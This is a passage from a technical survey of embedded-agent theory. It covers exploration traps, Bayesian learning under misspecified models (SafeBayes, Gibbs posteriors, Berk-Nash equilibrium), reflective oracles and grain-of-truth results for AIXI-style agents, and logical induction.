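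With a 1% chance of destruction at each try, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. More generally, the theorem shows that any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because they have to try everything only in situations that take up a lasting share of their time.

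The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent already in heaven would have nothing to gain from further exploration. The result also holds without this assumption for Thompson sampling, Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if destruction becomes inaccessible to it. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act. This is plausible for a robot among ordinary machinery, but the theorem doesn't prove it, and destruction might also become inaccessible because someone has fenced off hazards such as stairs. The theorem also gives no time limit, so an agent that explores as rarely as Inq might run for a very long time before it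 tries something fatal.

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret fall into traps. This result is worse because even asymptotic optimality, a much weaker requirement than low policy regret, leads to destruction or incapacity. Much of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

None of these results requires the true environment to be missing from the agent's hypotheses. AIXI gives positive weight to every computable environment, and Thompson sampling and Inq have their guarantees only when the truth is in the class. Adding hypotheses would therefore not make an embedded agent safe, and a guarantee that covers more environments forces the agent to test more possibilities. As a child, one of the 2020 paper's authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but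 he sensibly never tried, so he could never rule it out.

Cohen and colleagues therefore think it may be reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too great. But whether it stops in time depends on its prior. A prior that greatly exaggerates the danger of the staircase keeps the robot safe, while one that greatly exaggerates the danger of a harmless lever makes it miss the reward. In *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the theorem, Cohen points out that almost every policy is the best one for some prior, so maximising expected value guarantees little by itself. He thinks exploration isn't safe and that an agent should leave it to a person or another trusted party. He and others developed this idea into agents that learn from a mentor.

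## Bayesian updating with false models, from 2007

Unlike AIXI, an embedded agent usually has to learn with false hypotheses. Its posterior normally concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Berk (1966) proved this under certain conditions in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a similar result for much richer classes in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, with conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the class.

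The hypothesis closest to the truth can still lead to a terrible decision, and when the conditions of these theorems fail, the posterior may not even concentrate on that hypothesis.

### A good fit and a bad decision

Suppose acting leads to outcome A, outcome B or a disaster. A and B each bring a gain of 1, a disaster brings a loss of 1,000, and not acting is worth 0. The agent has watched others act and has two models of what happens, both false.

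| | A | B | Disaster | KL divergence from the truth | Expected value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | −9.01 |
| Model 1 | 0.505 | 0.4949 | 0.0001 | 0.036 | +0.90 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.229 | −9.01 |

Each observation raises the log odds of model 1 against model 2 by 0.193 on average, the difference between the two divergences. After 1,000 observations, the agent is practically certain of model 1. It therefore acts, expecting to gain 0.90 each time, but loses 9.01 on average.

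In 100 typical observations, the one disaster lowers model 1's log odds by 4.6, but the 50 As and 49 Bs together raise them by 23.9. Model 2 gives disaster exactly the right probability, but it loses because its relative frequency for A and B is badly wrong, even though whether A or B happens makes no difference to the decision.

A third model with the right chances for all three outcomes would solve the problem here. In a more complicated world, an agent can't get everything right. Some of its errors will be harmless and others disastrous, and KL divergence does not distinguish between them.

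### A lucky classifier

In the disaster example, the posterior at least finds the closer model. *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004; fuller version 2007) proves that the posterior can fail to do even that.

Their learner predicts a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Each hypothesis picks one feature and assumes that the label matches it, apart from random errors at some fixed rate. One good feature is wrong for, say, 20% of examples, and every other feature is wrong for 30%. These ordinary features are always correct on easy examples, but 60% of examples are hard, and on those each ordinary feature is a coin toss.

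After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, an ordinary feature has a chance of about 2^−600 of having matched every label. But the list is infinite, so one of the first 2^600 or so features probably has a perfect record. If the prior falls slowly along the list, with a weight of roughly 1/k for the k-th feature, that feature started with a weight of about 2^−600. Even if the good feature started with a weight of one half, the labels have a probability of only about 2^−722 under its 20% error rate. The lucky feature's posterior weight is therefore around 2^122 times the good feature's.

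More examples soon show that the lucky feature makes errors, but by then another feature further down the list has made none. The learner's error rate stays at about 30% forever, even if the good feature has a prior weight of 99%. If the good feature is wrong 20% of the time, the same construction works for ordinary features with error rates of up to about 36%.

The dominance inequality holds throughout. Each wrong prediction adds at least one bit to the learner's log loss, and the good hypothesis has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per example. The inequality therefore guarantees only that the learner's long-run error rate is at most 72%, a weaker guarantee than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

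Blackwell and Dubins' theorem would guarantee convergence if one of the hypotheses were true. None of them is true, because each uses only one feature and leaves out the information in the others. For instance, all the ordinary features agree on an easy example, which shows that they are almost certainly right.

Grünwald and Langford also prove that a simple rule succeeds where Bayes' rule fails. After m examples, it picks the hypothesis with the lowest value of

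share of errors so far + √((ln(1/prior weight) + ln m) / 2m).

After 1,000 examples, the lucky feature scores about 0.46 (0 + 0.46), and the good feature, which has a prior weight of one half, scores about 0.26 (0.20 + 0.06). The task is therefore learnable, and the failure comes from how Bayes' rule trades off fit against prior weight.

The failure occurs only with a very rich class of classifiers, and the posterior converges if the classifiers are finite in number or simple enough. Grünwald and Langford also concede that their classifiers output only yes or no, while statisticians mostly use this way of turning classifiers into probabilities when the outputs are real-valued.

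### Regression with easy points

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* reports a similar failure in linear regression, a much more common method that predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen toss a fair coin for each data point. On tails, they draw 50 inputs from a standard normal distribution and set the output to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise with variance 1/20. On heads, they set every input and the output to zero.

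The learner has 51 models, each using the first k inputs for some k from 0 to 50. Every model assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere. The closest hypothesis uses four inputs with the right coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, halfway between the two actual variances. The points at zero seem helpful because they lie exactly where this hypothesis predicts.

Until the learner has seen about 100 points, its average squared error is about three times that of the closest hypothesis. It also favours models with far too many inputs and underestimates its own errors. It eventually recovers, but much later if it can choose among 100 inputs instead of 50. In a second experiment, the noise has a constant variance, as the learner assumes, and the learner does very well with either number of inputs. The false assumption about noise therefore causes these problems.

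This happens because the mixture predicts too well under log loss. When all the inputs are zero, the coefficients don't matter, so a model with many uncertain coefficients makes a precise forecast. Its forecasts elsewhere are vaguer. This imitates the real pattern of the noise, which no single hypothesis can do. The mixture's log loss improves more on the points at zero than it worsens on the others, so the posterior puts its weight on hypotheses that individually predict the output badly.

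Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, after about 90 data points, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the closest single hypothesis. If the model and prior were right, a lead that large would have probability less than e^−30, about one in ten trillion.

Hypercompression requires some mixture of the hypotheses to be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis. The learner with two hypotheses about a fair coin meets this condition, since an equal mixture of 0.3 and 0.7 forecasts 0.5. Hypercompression benefits an agent that only cares about log loss. The regression learner does better than its best-in-class guarantee requires, but that guarantee covers log loss, and the learner needed low squared error.

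The authors admit that they chose their data "evilly", but de Heide later found several real data sets on which their proposed repair clearly did better than ordinary Bayes. So the problem is probably not confined to artificial examples.

### Updating on losses

One possible repair is to update on a loss that suits the task. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, work out how to do this for any loss, so a hypothesis no longer has to give probabilities. They require the updates to be coherent, meaning that updating on one observation and then another must give the same beliefs as updating on both together.

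This requirement almost determines the rule. Suppose that hypothesis g loses d more than hypothesis h on an observation, and that the learner then multiplies the odds of g against h by some factor f(d), which is smaller for larger d. After two observations with differences d₁ and d₂, the learner has multiplied the odds by f(d₁) × f(d₂). If it updates on both together, the total difference is d₁ + d₂, so the factor is f(d₁ + d₂). Coherence therefore requires

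f(d₁ + d₂) = f(d₁) × f(d₂).

The only decreasing functions with this property are f(d) = e^(−ηd), where η is a positive number. Each hypothesis therefore has a

new weight proportional to its prior weight × e^(−η × its total loss).

This is the Gibbs posterior. Bissiri and colleagues derive it more generally, as the beliefs that minimise the expected loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. The penalty must be a KL divergence for the updates to be coherent. The formula is the exponential-weights rule from prediction with expert advice, with a prior in place of equal starting weights, so log loss with η = 1 again gives Bayes' rule.

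Coherence does not determine the learning rate η. An agent that switches from counting its losses in dollars to cents has to divide η by 100 to keep the same beliefs. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the choice of η matters, because a learner who treats the resulting weights as probabilities must be prepared to bet at the odds they imply.

### Tempering and SafeBayes

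Another repair keeps log loss but sets the learning rate η below 1, which means raising every likelihood to the power η. Statisticians call this tempering. With η = 0.5, observing a single 1 multiplies the odds of the 0.7 hypothesis against the 0.3 hypothesis by 1.53 instead of 2.33. With η = 0, the data never change the learner's prior beliefs.

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* explains why a lower learning rate can help. Below some critical rate, the tempered posterior equals the ordinary posterior for an altered class of hypotheses. In that class, the true distribution replaces the closest original hypothesis, so the usual convergence theorems apply and the posterior concentrates there. A learner with rate η needs roughly 1/η times as much data, so it shouldn't set the rate much lower than necessary.

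The critical rate depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald's SafeBayes algorithm estimates a suitable rate from the data:

1. List some candidate rates, such as 1, 0.79, 0.63 and so on down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier data.
3. Record the average log loss of the individual hypotheses on that observation, weighted by this posterior.
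4. Choose the rate with the lowest total.

The method works because of its third step. Suppose the 0.3 and 0.7 hypotheses have equal weight. Their mixture forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.693 nats on a fair coin, while the average of their separate losses is 0.780 nats. SafeBayes scores a rate by the average loss, so hypercompression does not improve the score. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the rate by the mixture's loss instead, they got values close to 1 and predictions as bad as before.

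In the regression experiment, SafeBayes needs about twice as many data points as it does when the model is correct. This is about the best anyone could expect, since half of the points carry almost no information. When the model is correct, SafeBayes does only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

The theory is less complete. Grünwald's 2012 convergence proof assumes a limit on how much the hypotheses can differ in the probability they assign to the same outcome, and it applies to the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far. The chosen learning rate also depends on the order of the data, even when that order carries no information.

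Tempering does not stop the swings in the two-coin example. With a fixed rate of 0.1, each flip moves the log odds by 0.085 instead of 0.85. After 10,000 flips, the log odds still have a standard deviation of 8.5, and there is about a 59% chance that one of the hypotheses has more than 99% of the weight. After a million flips, the standard deviation is 85, the same as after 10,000 flips without tempering. There is no systematic reason for SafeBayes to select any particular rate here, because both hypotheses predict equally badly on average.

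If the learning rate fell as 1/√n, where n is the number of flips, the standard deviation of the log odds would stay at 0.85. The learner could still recognise a coin that came up 1 with probability 0.7, because the log odds would grow in proportion to √n.

McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that, for many smooth models, the choice of rate hardly affects predictions once the sample is reasonably large. Suppose a learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and sees 5,100 1s in 10,000 flips. Its forecast for the next flip is 0.51000 with a rate of 1 and 0.50998 with a rate of 0.1. The lower rate makes the learner less sure of the bias, with a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.005. These results are compatible with the regression experiment, where ordinary Bayes recovers with enough data.

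### Which problems the repairs solve

Tempering can help a posterior concentrate on the closest hypothesis, but it doesn't change which hypothesis is closest. In the disaster example, tempering at a rate of 0.1 reduces the average growth in the log odds of model 1 from 0.193 to 0.0193 per observation. After 1,000 observations, the agent is still almost certain of model 1 and still acts.

A Gibbs posterior can do better if it uses the loss from the decision itself. An agent that trusts model 1 acts, and one that trusts model 2 does not, so the agent can score each model by the payoff from following it. Acting loses 9.01 per trial on average, so in the long run the posterior weight moves to model 2.

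But this requires disasters in the data. Until the first one occurs, every trial counts in favour of model 1, and the chance of seeing none in 100 trials is 37%. Suppose the models start with equal weights and the agent acts when the posterior-weighted average of their expected values is positive. With η = 0.1, 24 trials without a disaster are enough to make it act, and the data have a 79% chance of starting with such a run. With η = 0.001, it would need about 2,300 such trials, and the chance of a run that long at the start is about one in ten billion. The agent is then safe mainly because model 2 had a large prior weight, which the data have barely changed.

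The agent in this example can learn from other people's disasters. If it could observe a disaster only by causing one it couldn't recover from, it would get the evidence too late to use.

A loss-based posterior also serves only one purpose at a time. In their supplementary material, Grünwald and van Ommen consider a learner that needs good predictions under both squared error and absolute error. The best prediction is the mean for squared error and the median for absolute error. If a machine costs 1,000 to repair in 1% of months and nothing in the rest, the mean monthly cost is 10 and the median is 0. They leave open how to build a posterior that gives both. When the aim is general understanding, they think SafeBayes is mostly useful as a warning, because a chosen learning rate well below 1 indicates that the model is wrong.

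*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) cites several other approaches, including updating on only part of the information in the data and replacing KL divergence with other measures of distance. Some of these measures are less sensitive to rare outcomes, which helps when the rare outcomes are recording errors but not when they are disasters. One such measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. On this measure, model 1 is 0.01 from the truth and model 2 is 0.30, so model 1 has an even bigger advantage than under KL divergence.

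*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) proposes judging a posterior by the predictions of the whole mixture. For the fair coin, the best mixture weights the 0.3 and 0.7 hypotheses equally, so a learner that found it would forecast 0.5 and stop swinging between them. In the disaster example, the best mixture under log loss gives model 2 about 15% of the weight. Acting then has an expected value of −0.57, so the agent rightly doesn't act. But the mixture still puts the chance of disaster at only 0.16%. If the loss from a disaster were 500 instead of 1,000, acting would have an expected value of +0.22 under the mixture, when the true value is −4.01.

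### When actions change the closest model

These repairs all assume that the agent doesn't influence the source of its data. If the agent's actions affect what it observes, then which hypothesis is closest to the truth can depend on those actions. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines an equilibrium for this situation. Each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs, and assigns probability only to the hypotheses that are closest in KL divergence to the data the players' strategies produce. Nash equilibrium is a special case in which the players' models are correct.

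The idea also applies to an agent on its own. Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two roads and has two hypotheses about its chance of arriving on time.

| Road | True chance | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| South | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

If the robot believes hypothesis 1, it takes the south road. The results there fit hypothesis 2 better, and under hypothesis 2 the north road looks best. But after a few trips north, the results fit hypothesis 1 better, so the robot goes back to the south road.

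In the Berk-Nash equilibrium, the robot takes the north road on about 9% of its trips, which makes the two hypotheses equally close to the truth. It gives hypothesis 1 a weight of 57%, at which the two roads look equally good. It expects to be on time for 66% of its trips but is on time for only 59%, slightly less than if it always went south. The robot's records show the shortfall, but neither hypothesis can explain it, and Bayes' rule can only move weight from one to the other.

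## Hypothesis classes that contain the agent, from 2015

The repairs to Bayes' rule are all meant for an agent whose hypotheses are false. Another response is to enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the truth, even when the truth includes the agent and other agents like it. That would restore realizability, and the convergence theorems would apply again.

### Why AIXI is outside its own class

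AIXI considers only environments that a program can run, but no program can compute AIXI's own actions. Its hypotheses therefore do not include a world that contains a second AIXI. Giving the agent more computing power does not help by itself, because its rivals may have the same power.

Much simpler agents have the same problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts with a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a set round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One of them never defects first. The class contains a best reply to any belief about which of these strategies the opponent is using. If tit-for-tat is added, the class can lack a best reply. The best reply can now be to defect first and later return to cooperation, in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat,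 and no strategy in the class does that.

### Reflective oracles

Two programs that try to predict each other by running each other never finish. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by letting programs toss coins and consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions a program could not answer alone. Every question to the oracle is whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p.

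The program in question may consult the same oracle. For programs that always finish, an oracle is reflective if its answers obey three rules:

- If the probability is above p, the answer is yes.
- If the probability is below p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any odds.

The third rule avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 0.5, then does the opposite of the answer. A fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and always output 1 after a no. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, and the rules allow a random answer. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the oracle has to answer yes 70% of the time, so that the program outputs 1 exactly 30% of the time.

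A program can still find another program's probability to any precision by querying the oracle at 0.5, then at 0.25 or 0.75, halving the range each time. Ten queries narrow the range to about 0.001. The program can't get only the exact comparison, which it would need to contradict the oracle.

To prove that a reflective oracle exists, Fallenstein and colleagues consider candidate oracles, each of which assigns every question a probability of answering yes. A candidate's answers determine how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the rules require. A fixed-point theorem shows that at least one candidate gives the answers the rules require of it. Random answers are essential to this step because they allow probabilities between a definite no and a definite yes.

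### Matching pennies with an oracle

An agent with two options can choose the better one by asking a single question. Suppose Ann and Ben play one round of matching pennies, in which the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. Ann wins if the coins match. She asks whether a certain program outputs 1 with a probability above 0.5, and plays heads if the answer is yes. The program outputs 1 with probability

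(expected payoff of heads − expected payoff of tails + 1) / 2.

If Ben plays heads with probability b, heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so the formula gives b. Ann therefore plays heads if b is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. Ben chooses the same way, but he wins if the coins differ, so he plays tails if Ann is more likely to play heads.

Suppose Ann is more likely to play heads. Then Ben plays tails for certain, so Ann also plays tails for certain, contradicting the assumption. A similar contradiction follows if she is more likely to play tails. The oracle's answers must therefore make each player choose heads exactly half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, so neither player needs a reason to randomise.

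Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads to it. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, and a different oracle leads to each outcome. Because the drivers share an oracle, they coordinate without having to learn anything about each other.

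### A class with a grain of truth

For agents that do have to learn, Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and take the class of all environments that programs with access to it can run. This class includes every computable environment. Some of the programs may run forever, so the oracle also distributes the missing probability among the possible outputs. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle assigns 1 a fixed probability from 0.4 to 0.7.

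Two facts put a Bayesian agent inside this class:

1. A program with the oracle can produce the forecasts of a mixture over the whole class, so the class contains an environment that behaves like the mixture.
2. A program with the oracle can act optimally in any environment in the class. It works out the values of the options as precisely as it needs to and compares them with a question like Ann's, which also deals with exact ties.

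A program with the oracle can therefore follow the best policy for the mixture. The class includes a computable game that contains several such agents, and each agent gives that game positive weight. This is the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer had assumed.

The solution avoids Nachbar's impossibility result because that result requires every random strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that takes only actions the random one is reasonably likely to take. The reflective class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list of programs, so it eventually takes an action that the opposing strategy would never take.

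Foster and Young's result relies on payoffs that vary by arbitrary real amounts, so that players are almost never exactly indifferent. In the reflective class, two options can have exactly equal values because of how the oracle treats programs that never finish.

### Play between reflective agents

A grain of truth makes an agent's forecasts accurate for the actions it takes. The implications for play depend on whether the agents know the game.

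Leike and colleagues stated that Bayesian agents in a known, infinitely repeated game would approach a Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer's theorem suggests. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, point out that the earlier paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies the result needs. They supply both, and they drop the earlier claim that the players must know the others are Bayesian.

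In repeated matching pennies, if the players care almost only about the next round, their choices come to resemble tosses of a fair coin. The choices of the players who used Laplace's rule never did.

Agents that do not know the game can get stuck playing suboptimal policies even if they have a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The first player wins two-thirds of the rounds. Either could win every round, the first by always playing heads and the second by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Neither switches, because both have dogmatic priors that deter any change of policy. Each correctly predicts the results of its current policy but is badly wrong about the alternatives.

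Agents that use Thompson sampling over the reflective class do better, because they explore more. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that in any computable game, the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best reply goes to one, even if the agents start out unaware that other players exist. But the agents may reply badly in situations that never arise in play. The result also relies on asymptotic optimality, so it doesn't account for whatever an agent lost in traps along the way.

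### Predicting actions and percepts together

Ordinary AIXI takes its actions as inputs and does not predict them. An embedded agent's actions are events in the world like any others, so it seems natural for the agent to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence, where a percept is an observation together with a reward. Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, which does this with the Solomonoff prior. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. The process that generates its actions is outside its hypothesis class, so the class again does not contain the true hypothesis.

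In the test case, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, and the reward equals the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because one of its hypotheses is a short program that copies its input, and the dominance inequality limits AIXI's total log loss. Joint AIXI has no such guarantee, because its weights also depend on how well each hypothesis predicts the actions.

Suppose one hypothesis gives each actual action a probability of 0.5 and each actual reward a probability of 1, while a second gives each action 0.9 and each reward 0.8. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the second hypothesis by 0.72/0.5, or 1.44, so they grow about 1,500-fold in 20 steps, even though the second hypothesis predicts rewards worse. If only the rewards counted, the odds would instead grow about 87-fold in favour of the first.

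The Solomonoff prior covers many more hypotheses, so this is not yet a failure. If a program could generate the actions, some hypothesis would predict both the actions and the rewards well. But Wyeth and Hutter show that for some uncomputable series of actions, the mixture's probability for the whole series of rewards goes to zero. They use the theorem behind the copied-bits example, a result that Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011.

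Solomonoff's rescaling again fixes the failure in every deterministic computable environment, although it only redistributes the probability that the mixture had given to the sequence stopping. In the failing case, joint AIXI must therefore repeatedly expect that there may be no next reward, rather than come to expect the wrong reward.

The practical importance of the failure is unclear, because the proof lets an adversary choose the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions to earn reward, and it may never produce a sequence that causes the failure. In the copying environment, for instance, the best action is always 1. If the agent kept choosing 1, the sequence would be computable and the mixture would learn it. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

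### Self-AIXI

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about both its environment and its own policy. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI without searching every sequence of future actions. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions using a mixture over policies, and chooses only its next action to maximise expected reward given that prediction. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to how people plan without knowing for certain what they will later do.

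Self-AIXI's own policy must be in the class of policies it considers, a condition called a grain of truth. The 2023 paper assumed this without constructing such a class. Wyeth and colleagues construct one with a reflective oracle, which lets the agent's predictions about itself refer to the agent making them.

Even if Self-AIXI accurately predicts its actual behaviour, it can still act suboptimally. Suppose waiting pays 0.5 per step, and pressing a button twice in a row opens a door to a reward of 1 per step forever, with no reward while pressing. With a discount factor of 0.9, pressing twice gives a discounted average reward of 0.81 per step. If Self-AIXI thinks that after a first press it has only a 5% chance of pressing again, and would otherwise wait forever, it values the first press at 0.468. This is less than the 0.5 from waiting, so it never presses. It would in fact press again after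 a first press, but it can't learn this because it never presses once.

The 2023 proof excluded such cases with an extra condition about behaviour off the agent's usual path. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition slightly unnatural and note that nobody has shown that any classes of policies and environments satisfy it.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove that Self-AIXI can come close to optimal without the condition. They developed the proof for a new agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment. AIQI takes a random action with a small fixed probability at every step, so it would sometimes press the button by chance and find out what happens. It also needs a grain of truth, in this case about the rewards its own policy will earn, and Kim and Lee again use a reflective oracle to provide it.

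### Agents that learn about others from themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) return to predicting actions and percepts together. Each of their agents' hypotheses describes a whole universe, including both the agent and its surroundings. Under such a hypothesis, an agent's own actions can be evidence about what others will do.

A preference for short programs makes this evidence important. If one agent takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 200, but two copies take only slightly more than 100 because the same description serves for both. A Solomonoff-style prior therefore gives much more weight to a universe with two copies than to one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

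This can change how the agents behave. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let q be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent. If the agent counts its own choice as evidence, its expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%, so such an agent cooperates when it faces an exact copy of itself.

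Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Its main rival, causal decision theory, recommends defecting, because the agent's choice does not cause the other player's. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents, which use reflective oracles, reach Nash equilibria because they follow the causal theory. Agents with equally accurate forecasts of what will happen can therefore act differently, depending on how they evaluate actions they might not take.

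Meulemans and colleagues face the same grain of truth problem, since the true universe contains an agent that reasons about all the universes in its class. They solve it by giving both the universes and the agents access to a reflective oracle. With the grain of truth in place, they prove that the agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs. But those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent hasn't tried. For example, an agent that always cooperates may keep believing that its partner would defect if it did, and never find out whether this is true.

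### Unlimited computation

Reflective oracles let an agent reason without contradiction about a world that contains it. Leike and colleagues describe a computer program that approximates such an oracle in stages. At stage k, the program drafts answers to the first k questions, rounding each probability to a multiple of 2^−k. It then runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks the answers against the rules a reflective oracle must satisfy. If no extension of the current draft passes, it backtracks.

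Every answer eventually settles, but the program never signals when one has. The search space is also enormous, with about 10^30 possible drafts for only ten questions at stage 10, although the program need not examine them all. Wyeth and Hutter still count the existence of such a procedure strongly in favour of reflective AIXI, because nobody has shown that one exists for AIXI itself without allowing small errors in its choices.

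But an agent that stops the search to act is an ordinary program, so Putnam's recipe defeats it, and the convergence theorems for the finished oracle do not cover it. Two agents that stop at different stages may also use different answers, which undermines the assumption that they share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for separate players. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of the same culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is natural for an agent that only predicts itself.

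Wyeth and Hutter consider the reliance on unlimited computation a serious limitation, partly because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat opportunities to improve itself. Faster hardware matters a great deal to a real agent but not to one that can already do any calculation. In most of these models, the world also can't alter the agent's program and can affect the agent only through its percepts. In 2012 Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more thoroughly embedded model, in which the agent is part of the data that the environment's computer processes and may overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

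Even if her class included the true hypothesis, an agent like Emmy would still need reasonable probabilities for the results of calculations she has not finished.

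## Beliefs that bounded traders cannot exploit, from 2016

A reasoner can be uncertain about something that already follows from what it knows, because it has not finished the calculation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues call this logical uncertainty in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their example is a computer with an unknown output. A reasoner could work out the output by thinking alone if the computer is calculating whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, but not if the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw.

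Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, every statement implies any provable statement. So if the digit is even, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is even, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem in 1950.

No program can meet this requirement for all of arithmetic. Suppose a program P did, giving every provable statement a probability of 1 and every disprovable one a probability of 0. Then a second program, Q, could use P to find the probability of the statement "Q outputs 1", and output 0 if that probability is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Since Q always finishes, its output is provable in arithmetic. If Q outputs 0, the statement is disprovable, but P gave it more than 0.5. If Q outputs 1, the statement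 is provable, but P gave it at most 0.5. P is wrong either way, much as every computable forecaster fails on the sequence from Putnam's recipe.

A reasoner that runs on a computer will therefore always have some inconsistent beliefs about arithmetic. It needs a standard for improving them.

### The Dutch book argument

One argument for the laws of probability treats beliefs as prices for bets. Suppose someone gives rain a probability of 0.6, and so will pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If they also give "no rain" a probability of 0.6, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each outcome for a total of 1.2. Whatever the weather, they get back 1 and lose 0.2. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In works published in the 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities must not allow one.

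This is too strict a requirement for a bounded reasoner. If the reasoner prices a ticket on the digit of π at 0.5, a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a sure profit of 0.5 by buying or selling the ticket. To be fully protected, the reasoner would have to know every mathematical truth that any bookmaker might know. The philosophers Ian Hacking (in 1967) and Ellery Eells (in 1990) called for a weaker condition.

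Garrabrant and colleagues weaken the Dutch book criterion in two ways. They limit the bookmaker's computing power, and they let the reasoner lose some money, as long as no such bookmaker can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited amount.

### The logical induction criterion

Every day, a reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at its posted prices. A slow theorem-prover also publishes more proofs each day.

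A trader is a strategy that turns the prices up to and including today's into orders to buy and sell. Garrabrant and colleagues place two restrictions on traders:

- A program must be able to write down the trader's strategy for day n in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This is what makes a trader efficiently computable.
- The orders must be continuous, so that a tiny change in prices changes them only slightly.

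Most shares are in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet, so their value is unknown. The criterion therefore uses their value in every plausible world, meaning every assignment of true and false that fits the proofs published so far. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market, and a reasoner that meets it is a logical inductor.

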